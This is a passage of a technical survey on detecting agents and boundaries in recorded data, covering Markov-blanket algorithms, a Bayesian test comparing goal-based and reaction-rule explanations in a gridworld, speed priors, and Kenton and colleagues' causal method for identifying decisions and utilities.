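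The zeros in the matrix also don't guarantee the independence that defines a blanket. Suppose a boundary variable records only whether a coin toss inside the object differs from one outside it. Neither toss affects the other, but an analyst who knows the record can work out one toss from the other. Beck and Ramstead attribute the independence to the lack of direct interaction, but it also requires that no boundary variable respond to both sides at once. Dividing the blanket into sensory and active variables would meet that requirement, but the algorithm uses a single boundary block and does not enforce the division.

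### What the algorithm found in four simulations

The first test was Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and the ball at the far end flies out. An older detector, which looks for a fixed boundary in the forces between balls, always picked the middle ball as the object. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the stationary ones as the environment. Balls joined the boundary only briefly, during collisions. In the second most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary, a ball swinging on one side was the object, and a ball swinging on the other was the environment.

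Beck and Ramstead point out that people see the toy in both ways. That is a reasonable defence of each solution, but the algorithm can still divide one system in two incompatible ways. The second solution also labels a ball "object" or "environment" depending on which side it is on.

The burning fuse was a better test of moving boundaries. Critics of the free energy principle had used flames as examples of things without a blanket because they have no fixed material. The researchers recorded fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along simulated fuses. In the best-scoring solution, the burning zone was the object, its leading and trailing edges were the boundary, and the burnt and unburnt fuse were the environment. When one flame went out, the object label disappeared. This solution answers the criticism that a blanket cannot move. However, some runs labelled the burnt fuse behind the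 flame as the object, which the researchers rejected because those runs had lower evidence bounds.

The third system was the Lorenz attractor, a set of three equations whose solution loops around one centre for a while and then switches unpredictably to another. The data contained only one moving point. The algorithm labelled it "object" near the left-hand centre, "environment" near the right-hand one and "boundary" during the switch between them. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as the algorithm detecting a change of phase. The result is also a warning for analysts looking for agents, because the algorithm assigned all three labels to a single point.

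The last system, Particle Lenia, simulates particles that attract or repel one another depending on distance. In the researchers' version, a random soup of particles forms a cell-like structure with a nucleus and a membrane, which later grows rotating, tail-like parts. The researchers allowed for eleven objects and the algorithm used five: the original soup, the early membrane, the later membrane, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. It separated nucleus from membrane but counted each twice because their behaviour changed, so five is not the number of objects present at the end. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching labels.

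These four results show that the method can follow a boundary through changing material. They are weak evidence that it finds the right boundary, since the researchers judged success largely by whether the labels matched human intuition, and none of the four systems contains an obvious agent. Beck and Ramstead also advise against relying on this version for prediction, because it treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise and its label probabilities soon become uniform without new data.

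Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, objects that the algorithm finds whichever blanket best fits the data, with no guidance about what that blanket should do. He is interested in product design, where a cup's surface has to serve a purpose, so he adds a penalty for boundaries that don't meet stated requirements. When the data are completely uninformative, the requirements alone determine the boundary, which Possati considers useful for a designer. An analyst trying to discover a boundary already in the data would have to make sure that the data, not the requirements, determined the result.

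### Unsupervised Agent Discovery

Unsupervised Agent Discovery is a simpler procedure that looks specifically for agents and tests the independence condition directly. It takes a table like the analyst's and works through five steps:

1. Discard columns that show too little activity.
2. Measure the mutual information between the remaining columns and sort them into *N* clusters, so that closely related columns end up together.
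3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage $\varepsilon$ between inside and outside.
4. If the test fails, choose a smaller *N*, so that there are fewer and larger clusters, and return to step 2.
5. Divide the columns of each cluster into internal, sensory and active variables, and treat everything else as external.

For the one-step condition, the leakage test is

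$$I(\mu_{t+1};\eta_{t+1}\mid \mu_t,s_t,a_t)\le\varepsilon$$

Clustering greatly reduces the number of groups to test, although the computation still grows combinatorially with the number of variables. However, any group that clustering doesn't propose is never tested. Because clustering relies on links between pairs of columns, it would miss the group formed by the two coin tosses and the column that compares them. The first step can also remove evidence. It would discard the temperature column of a perfectly heated hut because the heater keeps the temperature constant.

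The developer tried the procedure on simulated agents, each a simple controller, in a shared environment. The procedure combined agents that interacted or used the same resources. For example, when two animals graze in one meadow, whatever one eats leaves less for the other, so each animal's behaviour carries information about the other's. With a strict tolerance, the boundary around one animal fails the test and the procedure tries larger clusters. If no smaller clusters pass, it can end with a single cluster containing the whole world, which passes automatically because there is no outside for information to leak into.

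Combining the animals is arguably correct under the strict definition, since the two are not independent. But it is a serious problem for detecting agents, because analysts often most want to tell apart agents that compete, trade or cooperate. A higher tolerance might separate such agents, at the risk of accepting boundaries that cut through an agent.

The procedure also counted a set of identical solar panels as one agent. The panels were in different places, but sunlight changed their internal states and outputs in exactly the same way, so their columns matched and clustering put them together. This is another form of the problem of copies, which Doubrovinski addresses by disturbing one copy and watching where the disturbance goes. Here sunlight explains the whole match, so an analyst who accounted for it before clustering would find no remaining connection between the panels.

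The procedure also often mislabelled variables that rarely changed, because a recording with few changes contains little evidence about what causes them. An alarm that goes off once in ten thousand steps could be mislabelled even if it were the most important part of an agent. The developer redesigned the simulated controllers to avoid rare changes, so the reported successes come from systems adjusted to suit the method. An analyst with a fixed table could not make the same adjustment.

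Learning also complicates the search, because when an agent changes its policy halfway through a recording, the statistics differ before and after the change. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) uses Markov blankets to divide a recording into periods with different causal rules, which might help. In the reported tests, the method worked on synthetic and IT monitoring data, but only for linear relationships and two or three periods, and moments close to a change were hard to assign to a period.

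### Leaks and missing columns

No physical boundary is perfectly sealed. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) cites X-rays and gravity, which affect neurons without passing through the sense organs. One response is to accept small leaks. Suppose an outside coin toss overwrites an internal bit at one step in twenty. On the stricter test, the leak is about 0.025 bits per step. That boundary would fail with a tolerance of 0.01 bits and pass with a tolerance of 0.05, so the analyst needs to justify the tolerance they choose.

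*One person's modus ponens* (2022) defends blankets more generally by citing a proof that, as a system gains variables, the probability of finding a blanket between its parts approaches 1. The proof uses "soft" blankets, which allow some leakage. This is a good reply to the claim that blankets are too rare to describe real systems, but it makes blankets less useful for detection, because finding a soft blanket tells the analyst very little if nearly every large system contains one.

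Missing columns are harder to deal with than leaks. Suppose the programmer had deleted the rainfall column before handing over the table. Plant cover in two distant meadows would still rise and fall together, but nothing in the table would explain why. A boundary around either meadow would appear to leak, and Unsupervised Agent Discovery would tend to combine them. No tolerance reliably fixes this, because a missing common cause can produce a stronger connection than a real interaction does. The analyst can record more variables, or disturb one meadow and check whether the other changes.

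### Is the boundary in the system or in the model?

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish a "Pearl blanket", which is a tool for making inferences about variables in a model, from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. They object that the success of the mathematics does not justify treating a Pearl blanket as a Friston blanket, and that doing so requires additional philosophical premises.

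Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both are the same mathematical object in different settings. He compares them to the number 1, which is separated from 2 by no other natural numbers but by infinitely many real numbers. In his view, the free energy principle helps scientists build models of boundaries, which they can test against evidence and improve. He denies that it is meant to reveal boundaries in nature.

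Among the other commentaries, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) welcomes the distinction but argues for a continuum between the two readings. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Bruineberg and colleagues did not go far enough, and that Friston blankets fail to do what supporters of the principle want from them. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) objects that the flexible definition of a Friston blanket blurs the difference between observing and intervening.

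Ramstead's reply successfully defends the modelling practice, but it gives up the hope that a detector could discover where the animal ends. On this view, a detector finds only that a model with a boundary in a certain place accounts for the data better than the other models it tried. Beck and Ramstead accept this for their own algorithm, and say that its labels are useful for prediction and data compression but have no special metaphysical status.

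### From a thing to an agent

A boulder, a flame and a cell can all have blankets, so a blanket is not enough to identify an agent. Supporters of the free energy principle recognise a version of this problem. *The Markov blankets of life* distinguishes "mere" active inference from "adaptive" active inference and argues that only the adaptive kind makes a system autonomous.

The principle would narrow the gap if it showed that whatever lies inside a blanket has beliefs about the outside. Friston argued in 2013 that the internal variables would appear to encode accurate beliefs about the external ones. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that meet both definitions of a blanket but whose supposed beliefs can be arbitrarily far from the correct ones. Friston and colleagues replied that unlimited error is unremarkable in approximate inference, and that the belief belongs to the average internal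 state for each state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues had already questioned that newer version. If the blanket alone determines the average, it is unclear in what sense the inside holds the belief. Finding a blanket is therefore not enough to conclude that whatever lies inside it has beliefs.

The mathematics of a blanket is also symmetric, so it doesn't identify which side is the agent. Beck and Ramstead show that an analyst can calculate a policy from a blanket's history, as the probability of each action given past sensory values, $P(a_t\mid s_{<t})$. The same history gives the probability of each sensory value given past actions, $P(s_t\mid a_{<t})$, which is the environment's "policy". For the grazing animal, the first describes how it moves in response to the meadow, and the second describes how the meadow responds to its movements. The analyst still has a candidate system with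 labelled inputs and outputs, and can test whether a goal explains its responses better than a simple reaction rule does.

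## Comparing a goal explanation with a reaction-rule explanation

Orseau and colleagues turn this test into a calculation. For the grazing animal, an input might be what it sees and an output the direction it steps. One explanation treats the animal as a *device*, whose rule maps inputs directly to outputs. The other treats it as an agent that chooses outputs because they serve a goal. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent, based on how well each explanation predicts the record.

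### Why fitting a goal is not enough

The usual methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that a system has a goal and infer only which one, so they would find a goal for the boulder too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that the analyst's model of how goals produce behaviour may be wrong. Experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions. One is that the system maximises its utility perfectly, which an analyst can't assume before knowing whether the system is an agent.

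Economists have a version of the method that can rule out a goal explanation. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies it to an adversary's radar. The observer probes the radar, for instance with a drone's manoeuvres, and tests whether its responses maximise some utility. Afriat's theorem gives a condition that the responses meet if and only if they maximise a utility for which more of anything is always better. This requirement excludes the trivial utility that is the same for every outcome.

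Suppose the animal has four hours a day to gather food. On day 1, grass takes one hour per kilo and berries take two, and the animal gathers two kilos of berries. On day 2 the times are reversed, and it gathers two kilos of grass. On each day it could have gathered the other day's food in two hours and had time left for more. Its first choice therefore implies that it prefers the berries to the grass, and its second implies the opposite.

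In the theorem's terms, let $\alpha_k$ be the hours per kilo on day $k$ and $\beta_k$ the food gathered. Some utility fits the record if and only if there are numbers $\phi_k$ (the utility of each day's food) and $\lambda_k>0$ (the value of an extra hour) such that, for every pair of days $k$ and $s$,

$$\phi_s-\phi_k\le\lambda_k\,\alpha_k\cdot(\beta_s-\beta_k)$$

The animal's two days give $\phi_2-\phi_1\le-2\lambda_1$ and $\phi_1-\phi_2\le-2\lambda_2$. Each day's food would have to be worth less than the other's, so no utility fits.

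Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. A machine that always spends half its time on each food would pass, because it behaves as if it were maximising the product of the two amounts. The rule "spend half the time on each" explains its behaviour at least as well. The analyst therefore needs a way to compare the goal with rules like that one. Orseau and colleagues provide one by adding devices to inverse reinforcement learning.

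### Building the two mixtures

Many devices and many goals might account for the same record. Orseau and colleagues average over all the candidates of each kind, giving each one a weight that represents its probability before any data. The result is called a *mixture*. If $x$ is the sequence of inputs and $y$ the sequence of outputs, the device mixture is

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x)$$

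where $d(y\mid x)$ is the probability that device $d$ gives to the recorded outputs and $w_d$ is its weight.

The agent mixture takes more work, because a goal doesn't directly give a probability to an action. The analyst first needs a model of the environment, which they use to calculate the best action or actions in each situation for each goal $u$. They then assume that the agent is nearly optimal. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ it takes one of the best actions, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it takes one of the others. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is unknown, so Orseau and colleagues treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and average over them. For a record of $T$ steps, this gives

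$$\pi_u(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T^+}^{-1}\prod_{\text{best}}\frac{1}{n_k}\prod_{\text{other}}\frac{1}{A-n_k}$$

Here $T^+$ is the number of steps on which the system took a best action, $A$ is the number of possible actions, and $n_k$ is the number of equally good best actions at step $k$. The first product covers the steps on which the system took a best action and the second covers the rest. The agent mixture is then the weighted average over goals:

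$$M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$

Before seeing the record, Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

### The gridworld

The experiments use a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four fixed balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The four possible goals, one for each balloon, each have a weight of one quarter. The agent model includes a complete map of the grid.

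A device uses much less information. It responds only to what is directly in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or a balloon of one of the four colours) and to its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four last moves make 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of the four moves to each context, so there are $4^{24}$ possible deterministic devices, or about $2.8\times10^{14}$.

Orseau and colleagues don't list these devices one by one. They let each context have its own probabilities for the four moves and average over all possible values. If the triangle has been in context $c$ a total of $T_c$ times and made move $i$ on $T_{c,i}$ of them, the result is

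$$M_d(y\mid x)=\prod_c\frac{3!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

This is the same as predicting each move from past counts, with a probability of $(T_{c,i}+1)/(T_c+4)$. On the first visit to a context, every move has a probability of one quarter. After nine visits with the same move each time, that move has a probability of 10/13.

The table gives the *negative log likelihood* of each path under each mixture, which is minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability, in nats. A lower value means the mixture fits the path better. The odds in the last column come from the two likelihoods in each row.

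| Path | Device | Agent | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Switching goals, with a switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | $7\times10^{14}$ to 1 for agent |
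| Switching goals, without it | 64.49 | 92.14 | $10^{12}$ to 1 for device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

On the straight path, the agent mixture is better by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats. The record is therefore $e^{6.85} \approx 940$ times as probable under the agent mixture, and the posterior probability of "agent" is 940/941, or 0.999.

The printed results for the wall-following path are inconsistent. Its two likelihoods differ by 25.46 nats, so the negative log posterior for "agent" should be almost exactly 25.46, but the paper gives 17.24. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The verdict is "device" either way, since even 17.24 would mean odds of about 30 million to 1. The mismatch for the circling path is much smaller, with 19.40 printed and 19.47 implied by the likelihoods.

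### Where the scores come from

The formulas show why the circling path looks like a device. If the triangle enters a context six times and always makes the same move, the device mixture gives those moves a probability of 1/84. Four such contexts cover 24 steps of a circle, for a total negative log probability of $4\ln84$, or 17.7 nats, close to the reported 18.01. Guessing each of the 25 moves at random would give 34.7 nats. The agent mixture, at 37.48, does worse than guessing, because no balloon explains why the triangle keeps turning.

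For the straight path, the agent mixture has less to learn. If a path has 19 moves, all of them best moves, and the triangle made ten of them where two moves were equally good, the total is $\ln4$ for the choice among four goals, plus $\ln20$ for the unknown error rate and $10\ln2$ for the ties. This comes to 11.31 nats, as in the table.

An agent can score well without being efficient. On the slow route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. It still looks like an agent because the balloon is hard to reach and the device rules explain the path even less well than the goal does.

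On the random path, both mixtures do slightly worse than guessing, which would have a total log loss of 138.6 nats over 100 steps. The posterior for "device" is still 0.92, because the calculation assumes that one of the two mixtures is right. Reporting only the posterior would hide the fact that neither explanation is any good, so it would be better to report the likelihoods too, along with the score for guessing.

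Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one could say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but they argue that this description loses its appeal once a simple reaction rule is available. This seems right, though the experiment doesn't show it. The only goals in the mixture are the four balloons, so the figure of 45.55 shows that the triangle isn't seeking a balloon. It is not evidence against a goal of avoiding walls.

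### Letting the agent change its mind

In the switching path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards the green one. No single goal explains the whole path, so the basic agent mixture scores 92.14, much worse than the device mixture, and the odds are about a trillion to 1 for "device". Orseau and colleagues then allow the goal to change with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. This improves the agent mixture's score to 30.30 and changes the odds to about 700 trillion to 1 for "agent".

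The triangle's moves are identical in both calculations. The second verdict could still be right, since people do change their minds and a good model of agents should allow for it. But the huge odds measure how well two particular sets of explanations fit, not whether the analyst chose the right sets. The analyst also made no similar allowance for devices to change their rules halfway.

Orseau and colleagues used the switching prior only for this path. Using it throughout would have been fairer, though it probably wouldn't have reversed the other results. When a system never switches, the prior adds at most $\ln(t+1)$ nats. Over the 66 steps of the slow route, that is 4.2 nats, which is less than the agent mixture's 11.49-nat lead there.

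The experiments are best read as showing that the calculation works as intended. An experimenter can make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so there was no independent fact about its goals to check the method's conclusions against. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. In a richer setting, the analyst would have to supply a model of the environment and calculate the best actions for every candidate goal, which could take a great deal of computation.

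### What happens when the mixtures include everything

One way to avoid choosing a small set of devices is to include every device a computer could run. Orseau and colleagues consider a *universal prior*, which gives a device a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ if its description takes $\ell$ bits, so simple rules start with more weight than complicated ones. If any computable rule describes the system, the weighted mixture of devices soon predicts almost as well as that rule.

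The trouble is that some of these devices are agents under another name. A program could read a description of a goal, work out the best action and output it. Suppose this program, which Orseau and colleagues call an "interpreter", takes $c$ bits. Any goal that takes $\ell$ bits to state then has a matching device of $\ell+c$ bits that makes exactly the same predictions. Adding up over all goals gives

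$$M_d(y\mid x)\ge2^{-c}M_g(y\mid x)$$

The odds in favour of "agent" can therefore never exceed $2^c$ to 1, however long the record is. A 10-bit interpreter would give a limit of 1,024 to 1. A real interpreter would be longer, but its length depends on the programming language. In a language with planning built in, $c$ would be close to zero, so no behaviour could raise the odds of "agent" over "device" much above 1 to 1.

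Conversely, a goal can reward the system for doing exactly what a given device would do. *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, whose lead author also worked on the 2018 paper, proves that for every deterministic system, some combination of goal and environment makes its behaviour the only optimal one. The paper describes this as a challenge for the Bayesian test. Penalising complexity is a reasonable response, since a goal of this kind has to contain the whole device and so is no shorter than the device. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) likewise mentions penalising complex utility functions as one way to stop every policy from counting as goal-directed.

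A *speed prior* changes the comparison by penalising slow programs as well as long ones. In the version proposed by Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, the prior probability of a sequence $y$ is

$$S(y)=\sum_{p\to y}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,y)}$$

The sum covers every program $p$ that produces $y$, where $|p|$ is the program's length and $t(p,y)$ is its running time. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. If planning makes the interpreter a million times slower than a direct rule, the disguised agent loses about 20 bits, and the limit on the odds for "agent" rises accordingly.

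This solution introduces the opposite bias. Every device is penalised for its running time, but the agent mixture calculates the best actions with no time penalty. Even a device that produces one output per unit of time loses about ten bits over 1,000 outputs. Orseau and colleagues recognise that everything may then look like an agent, and they suggest compensating by giving a goal of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. They don't show that doubling the penalty is the right correction. The priors are also hard to use in practice, because nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, and Filan and colleagues prove that their speed prior is computable, but not in polynomial time. The gridworld experiments use neither prior.

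### A single choice

Kenton and colleagues object that the method fails in very simple settings. If a system makes one choice between two actions, its behaviour already has a very short description, and mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

Suppose the mouse on the ice chooses once between left and right, and the cheese is usually on the right. For two actions and one context, the device mixture gives "right" a probability of one half. The agent mixture does too, because the mouse's error rate could be anything from 0 to 1. So the posterior probability that the mouse is an agent stays at one half.

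Repeating the same trial can't distinguish "it wants the cheese" from "it goes right". After 1,000 trials in which the mouse always goes right, the mixture for each explanation gives the record the same probability, 1/1,001.

Varying the trials does help. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese, which is on the left in 50 trials and on the right in the other 50, and the mouse always goes towards it. The device mixture needs two rules, one for each position, and assigns the record a probability of $(1/51)^2$. The agent mixture needs only one goal and assigns the record a probability of 1/101, so the odds for "agent" are about 26 to 1. The method therefore favours the goal explanation when one goal replaces several rules. In Kenton and colleagues' example there is only one rule to replace, so the posterior is one half. That is a fair summary of the record, but it is of no use to an analyst who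 needs to know whether the mouse's choice is a decision.

Even the 26 to 1 ratio depends on which devices the analyst includes in the comparison. If the analyst adds the rule "go to the side where the cheese is", the agent explanation loses most of its advantage.

### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues also object that the method may classify their rock, which fits a pipe by chance, as an agent, because the classification depends only on what a system actually does.

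The gridworld formulas can lead to this mistake. If an object slides right for 20 steps along a corridor until it hits the red balloon, and moving right is the only best move at every step, the red goal alone contributes $\tfrac14\times\tfrac1{21}=\tfrac1{84}$ to the agent mixture. The cell ahead is empty 19 times and holds a balloon once, so the device mixture is $\tfrac1{1540}\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{6160}$. The formulas therefore give odds of at least 73 to 1 that the sliding object is an agent.

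This happens because the device mixture gives no extra prior weight to rules like "keep going". An analyst who knew something about sliding objects could replace the 24-context rules with four simple devices, one for each direction, that have the same range of error rates as the agents. The device mixture would then also give the path a probability of 1/84, and the odds would be even.

Orseau and colleagues can reply that there is no mistake, because they intend their definition to be relative to an observer. The posterior is a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Someone who knows about rocks will include "stays where it is" among the likely devices, and so will have no reason to call the rock an agent. Someone who considers too few devices may predict the sliding object better by assigning it a goal.

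Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), who criticise attempts to measure goal-directedness, reach a similar view in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They imagine a "cheese-craving stone" that can't move, so its random and optimal behaviour are indistinguishable. They conclude from cases like this that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues could accept most of this as a description of their own method.

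This reply makes "the probability that the system is an agent" an odd phrase. Bayes' rule divides belief between hypotheses that can't both be true, but Orseau and colleagues hold that every physical system can be described in both ways. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* likewise states that a mechanistic description and one in terms of goals and beliefs are not "two competing hypotheses". It seems safer to read 940 to 1 as a comparison of predictions, in which these particular goals made the record 940 times as probable as these particular rules did.

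The reply also doesn't address the part of the objection that matters most for safety. Suppose a plumber chose a rock to block a pipe, and an identical rock rolled into an identical pipe by chance. If the analyst treats the plumber and the rock as one system and records only whether water gets through, the two records are the same. Any observer who uses the same mixtures must then give both systems the same posterior. But only the plumber would adapt to a wider pipe, which is the difference that matters to Kenton and colleagues.

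A more varied record would narrow the gap without any change to the formulas. If the red balloon had been in several places, an object that seeks it would have turned toward it, while one that just slides would have kept its course. The balloons in the experiments never move, and an analyst with a passive record has to hope that the world happened to vary in a way that distinguishes the two.

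## Finding decisions by changing how the world responds

An experimenter who can rerun the world can create useful variation instead of waiting for it to occur. They can move the red balloon, or make the ice carry the mouse the wrong way, and then check whether the system changes what it does. Kenton and colleagues build their method on experiments like these. Their paper, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

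The mouse on the ice fits this definition. If the cheese moved to the left, or the ice began to carry the mouse the wrong way, going left would work better, and a mouse that knew about the change would presumably switch. The method applies this reasoning to a set of variables of unknown type and produces a diagram showing which are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions and goals belong to the same agent.

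### From influence diagrams to causal games

An *influence diagram*, a tool older than the method, is a graph of a decision problem with three types of variable. A decision-maker sets the *decision* variables, tries to raise the *utility* variables, and doesn't directly set the *chance* variables. In the mouse's diagram, its choice $D$ is a decision variable, its position $X$ is a chance variable, and getting the cheese, $U$, is a utility variable. The arrows run $D \to X \to U$. Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended these diagrams to several decision-makers with different goals.

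Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, also required the arrows to represent causes, so that the diagram predicts what interventions would do. They call the result a *causal game*. In both frameworks the modeller assigns the types. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, instead infer the types from experiments. One practical reason they give is that influence diagrams can help researchers spot risks in a training set-up before they train anything, but only if the diagram models that set-up accurately.

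### Treating the rules as variables

The chain $D \to X \to U$ does not show how slippery the ice is, how often the cheese is on the right, or why the mouse goes the way it does. A *mechanised causal model* adds a variable for each of these. The original variables are called *object-level variables*, and each has exactly one *mechanism variable*, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes.

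| Object-level variable | Mechanism variable | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| $D$, the mouse's choice | $\tilde D$, its policy | Go right |
| $X$, its position | $\tilde X$, the ice | $X$ matches $D$ with probability $p = 0.75$ |
| $U$, whether it gets the cheese | $\tilde U$, the placing of the cheese | Cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ |

Mechanism variables can also affect one another, and these effects can be used to detect agents. Causal modellers usually assume that there are none. For example, average altitude differs between countries, but physics makes temperature depend on altitude in the same way in each of them. The assumption fails for the mouse because its policy depends on the ice and on where the cheese is placed, so its mechanised graph has arrows from $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$.

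These arrows seem to point backwards in time, since the mouse chooses before it slides and slides before it eats. Kenton and colleagues explain the puzzle with a *bandit algorithm*, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards. The reward rule affects the reward in round 1, and that reward affects the program's policy in round 2. If a modeller leaves the round 1 choice and reward out of the graph, a direct arrow runs from the round 1 reward rule to the round 2 policy. The reward rule is the same in every round, so the modeller can merge the rounds and draw a single arrow from the reward rule to the policy. This arrow exists because the program has learned from earlier rounds what tends to happen later in each one, so nothing has travelled back in time.

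### Changes that an agent can learn about

An *object-level intervention* sets the value of a variable in a single trial, after the mouse has settled on its policy. For example, the experimenter might lift the mouse onto the left-hand square. This changes where the mouse is and whether it eats, but not its policy, because the mouse had no warning.

A *mechanism intervention* changes the rule itself in a way that any agent present can discover. The experimenter might treat the floor so that the mouse usually slides to the side opposite its choice. They would run trials on this floor until the mouse's behaviour stopped changing, then watch many more to measure its new policy. (An exact measurement would take infinitely many.) With people, the experimenter can shorten this process by telling them what has changed.

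The distinction comes from Hammond and colleagues, who call the two kinds "post-policy" and "pre-policy" interventions. They stress that it depends on what the agents know when they choose, not on the order of events in the game. Their main example is a job market in which half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. Going to university lowers a hard worker's utility by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, while getting a job raises either's by 5. A firm's hiring system has data on whether an applicant went to university but not on whether they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

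In one equilibrium of this game, lazy workers never go to university and hard workers go half the time. The system hires every graduate and four in five of the others. Suppose a lottery instead sends each worker to university with probability one half. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, its system carries on as before, and the average worker's utility is $\tfrac12(5 - 1.5) + \tfrac12(4) = 3.75$. If the firm does know, it realises that degrees no longer distinguish hard workers from lazy ones. Its best policy is then to hire everyone, which raises the average worker's utility to 4.25. An experimenter who made the change secretly would not see the firm adapt.

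Real interventions are often visible to some agents and hidden from others. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to cover these cases, so that each agent can adapt to the changes it knows about.

### Finding the arrows

Kenton and colleagues first need to recover the mechanised graph from experiments. They use a procedure called *leave-one-out* discovery, which tests every ordered pair of variables, object-level and mechanism alike:

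1. Pick a variable $V$ to watch and a variable $W$ to change.
2. Fix all the other variables by intervention.
3. Change $W$ and compare the distribution of $V$ before and after.
4. Draw an arrow from $W$ to $V$ if the distribution changes for any setting of the other variables.

Fixing everything else ensures that any effect of $W$ on $V$ is direct. For example, when the experimenter holds the mouse's position fixed, its choice doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese, so there is no arrow from $D$ to $U$. The procedure also works when the mechanism variables affect each other in a loop, as when two firms each set prices in response to the other.

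The arrows into the mouse's policy depend on which choice is better. Going right finds the cheese with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ and going left finds it with probability $(1-p)q + p(1-q)$. The advantage of going right is the difference between them:

$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

The advantage starts at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, the gap between 0.70 and 0.30. If the experimenter sets $q = 0.1$, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the advantage becomes $-0.4$. Going right then succeeds with probability 0.30 and going left with 0.70, so the mouse's policy flips and the procedure draws an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. If the experimenter puts $q$ back to 0.9 and sets $p = 0.25$, the mouse usually slides the wrong way, so its policy flips again and the procedure draws an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. Changing both at once would hide the response, because the two reversals cancel out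 and going right is best again.

The change also has to be large enough to change which policy is best. If the experimenter lowers $q$ only to 0.6, going right still succeeds with probability 0.55, so even an attentive mouse has no reason to change its policy. An experimenter who never lowered $p$ or $q$ below one half would find no arrows into the policy and would conclude that the mouse was not an agent.

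The procedure requires many experiments. If every rule in the mouse's world is deterministic, there are two possible policies, four possible rules for the ice and four for the cheese. Checking every pair of variables still involves 640 combinations of settings, each of which may need many trials. The thirty-column table would have sixty variables once it included the mechanisms. Even with two settings per variable, there would be about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ combinations. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out is not necessarily the most efficient procedure, and suggest that experimenters could substitute faster discovery algorithms, which usually require extra assumptions.

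The table also contains only object-level columns. Ryan Carey, who co-wrote the paper on causal games, commented on Kenton and colleagues' forum post that the definition works well when the variables divide neatly into object-level and mechanism nodes. The programmer is well placed to make that division because the simulator's code has a separate rule for each quantity. An analyst with only the table would have to guess what the mechanisms are.

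### Telling ends from means

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse only wants the cheese. To separate what an agent values from what it merely uses, the experimenter cuts links in the causal chain and checks which responses remain. Each cut is a mechanism intervention. The experimenter changes a variable's rule so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes, and lets the mouse learn about the change.

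Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ a *terminal edge* if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter stops $W$ from affecting anything further down the graph.
- $\tilde V$ no longer responds to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter stops $V$ from affecting anything further down the graph.

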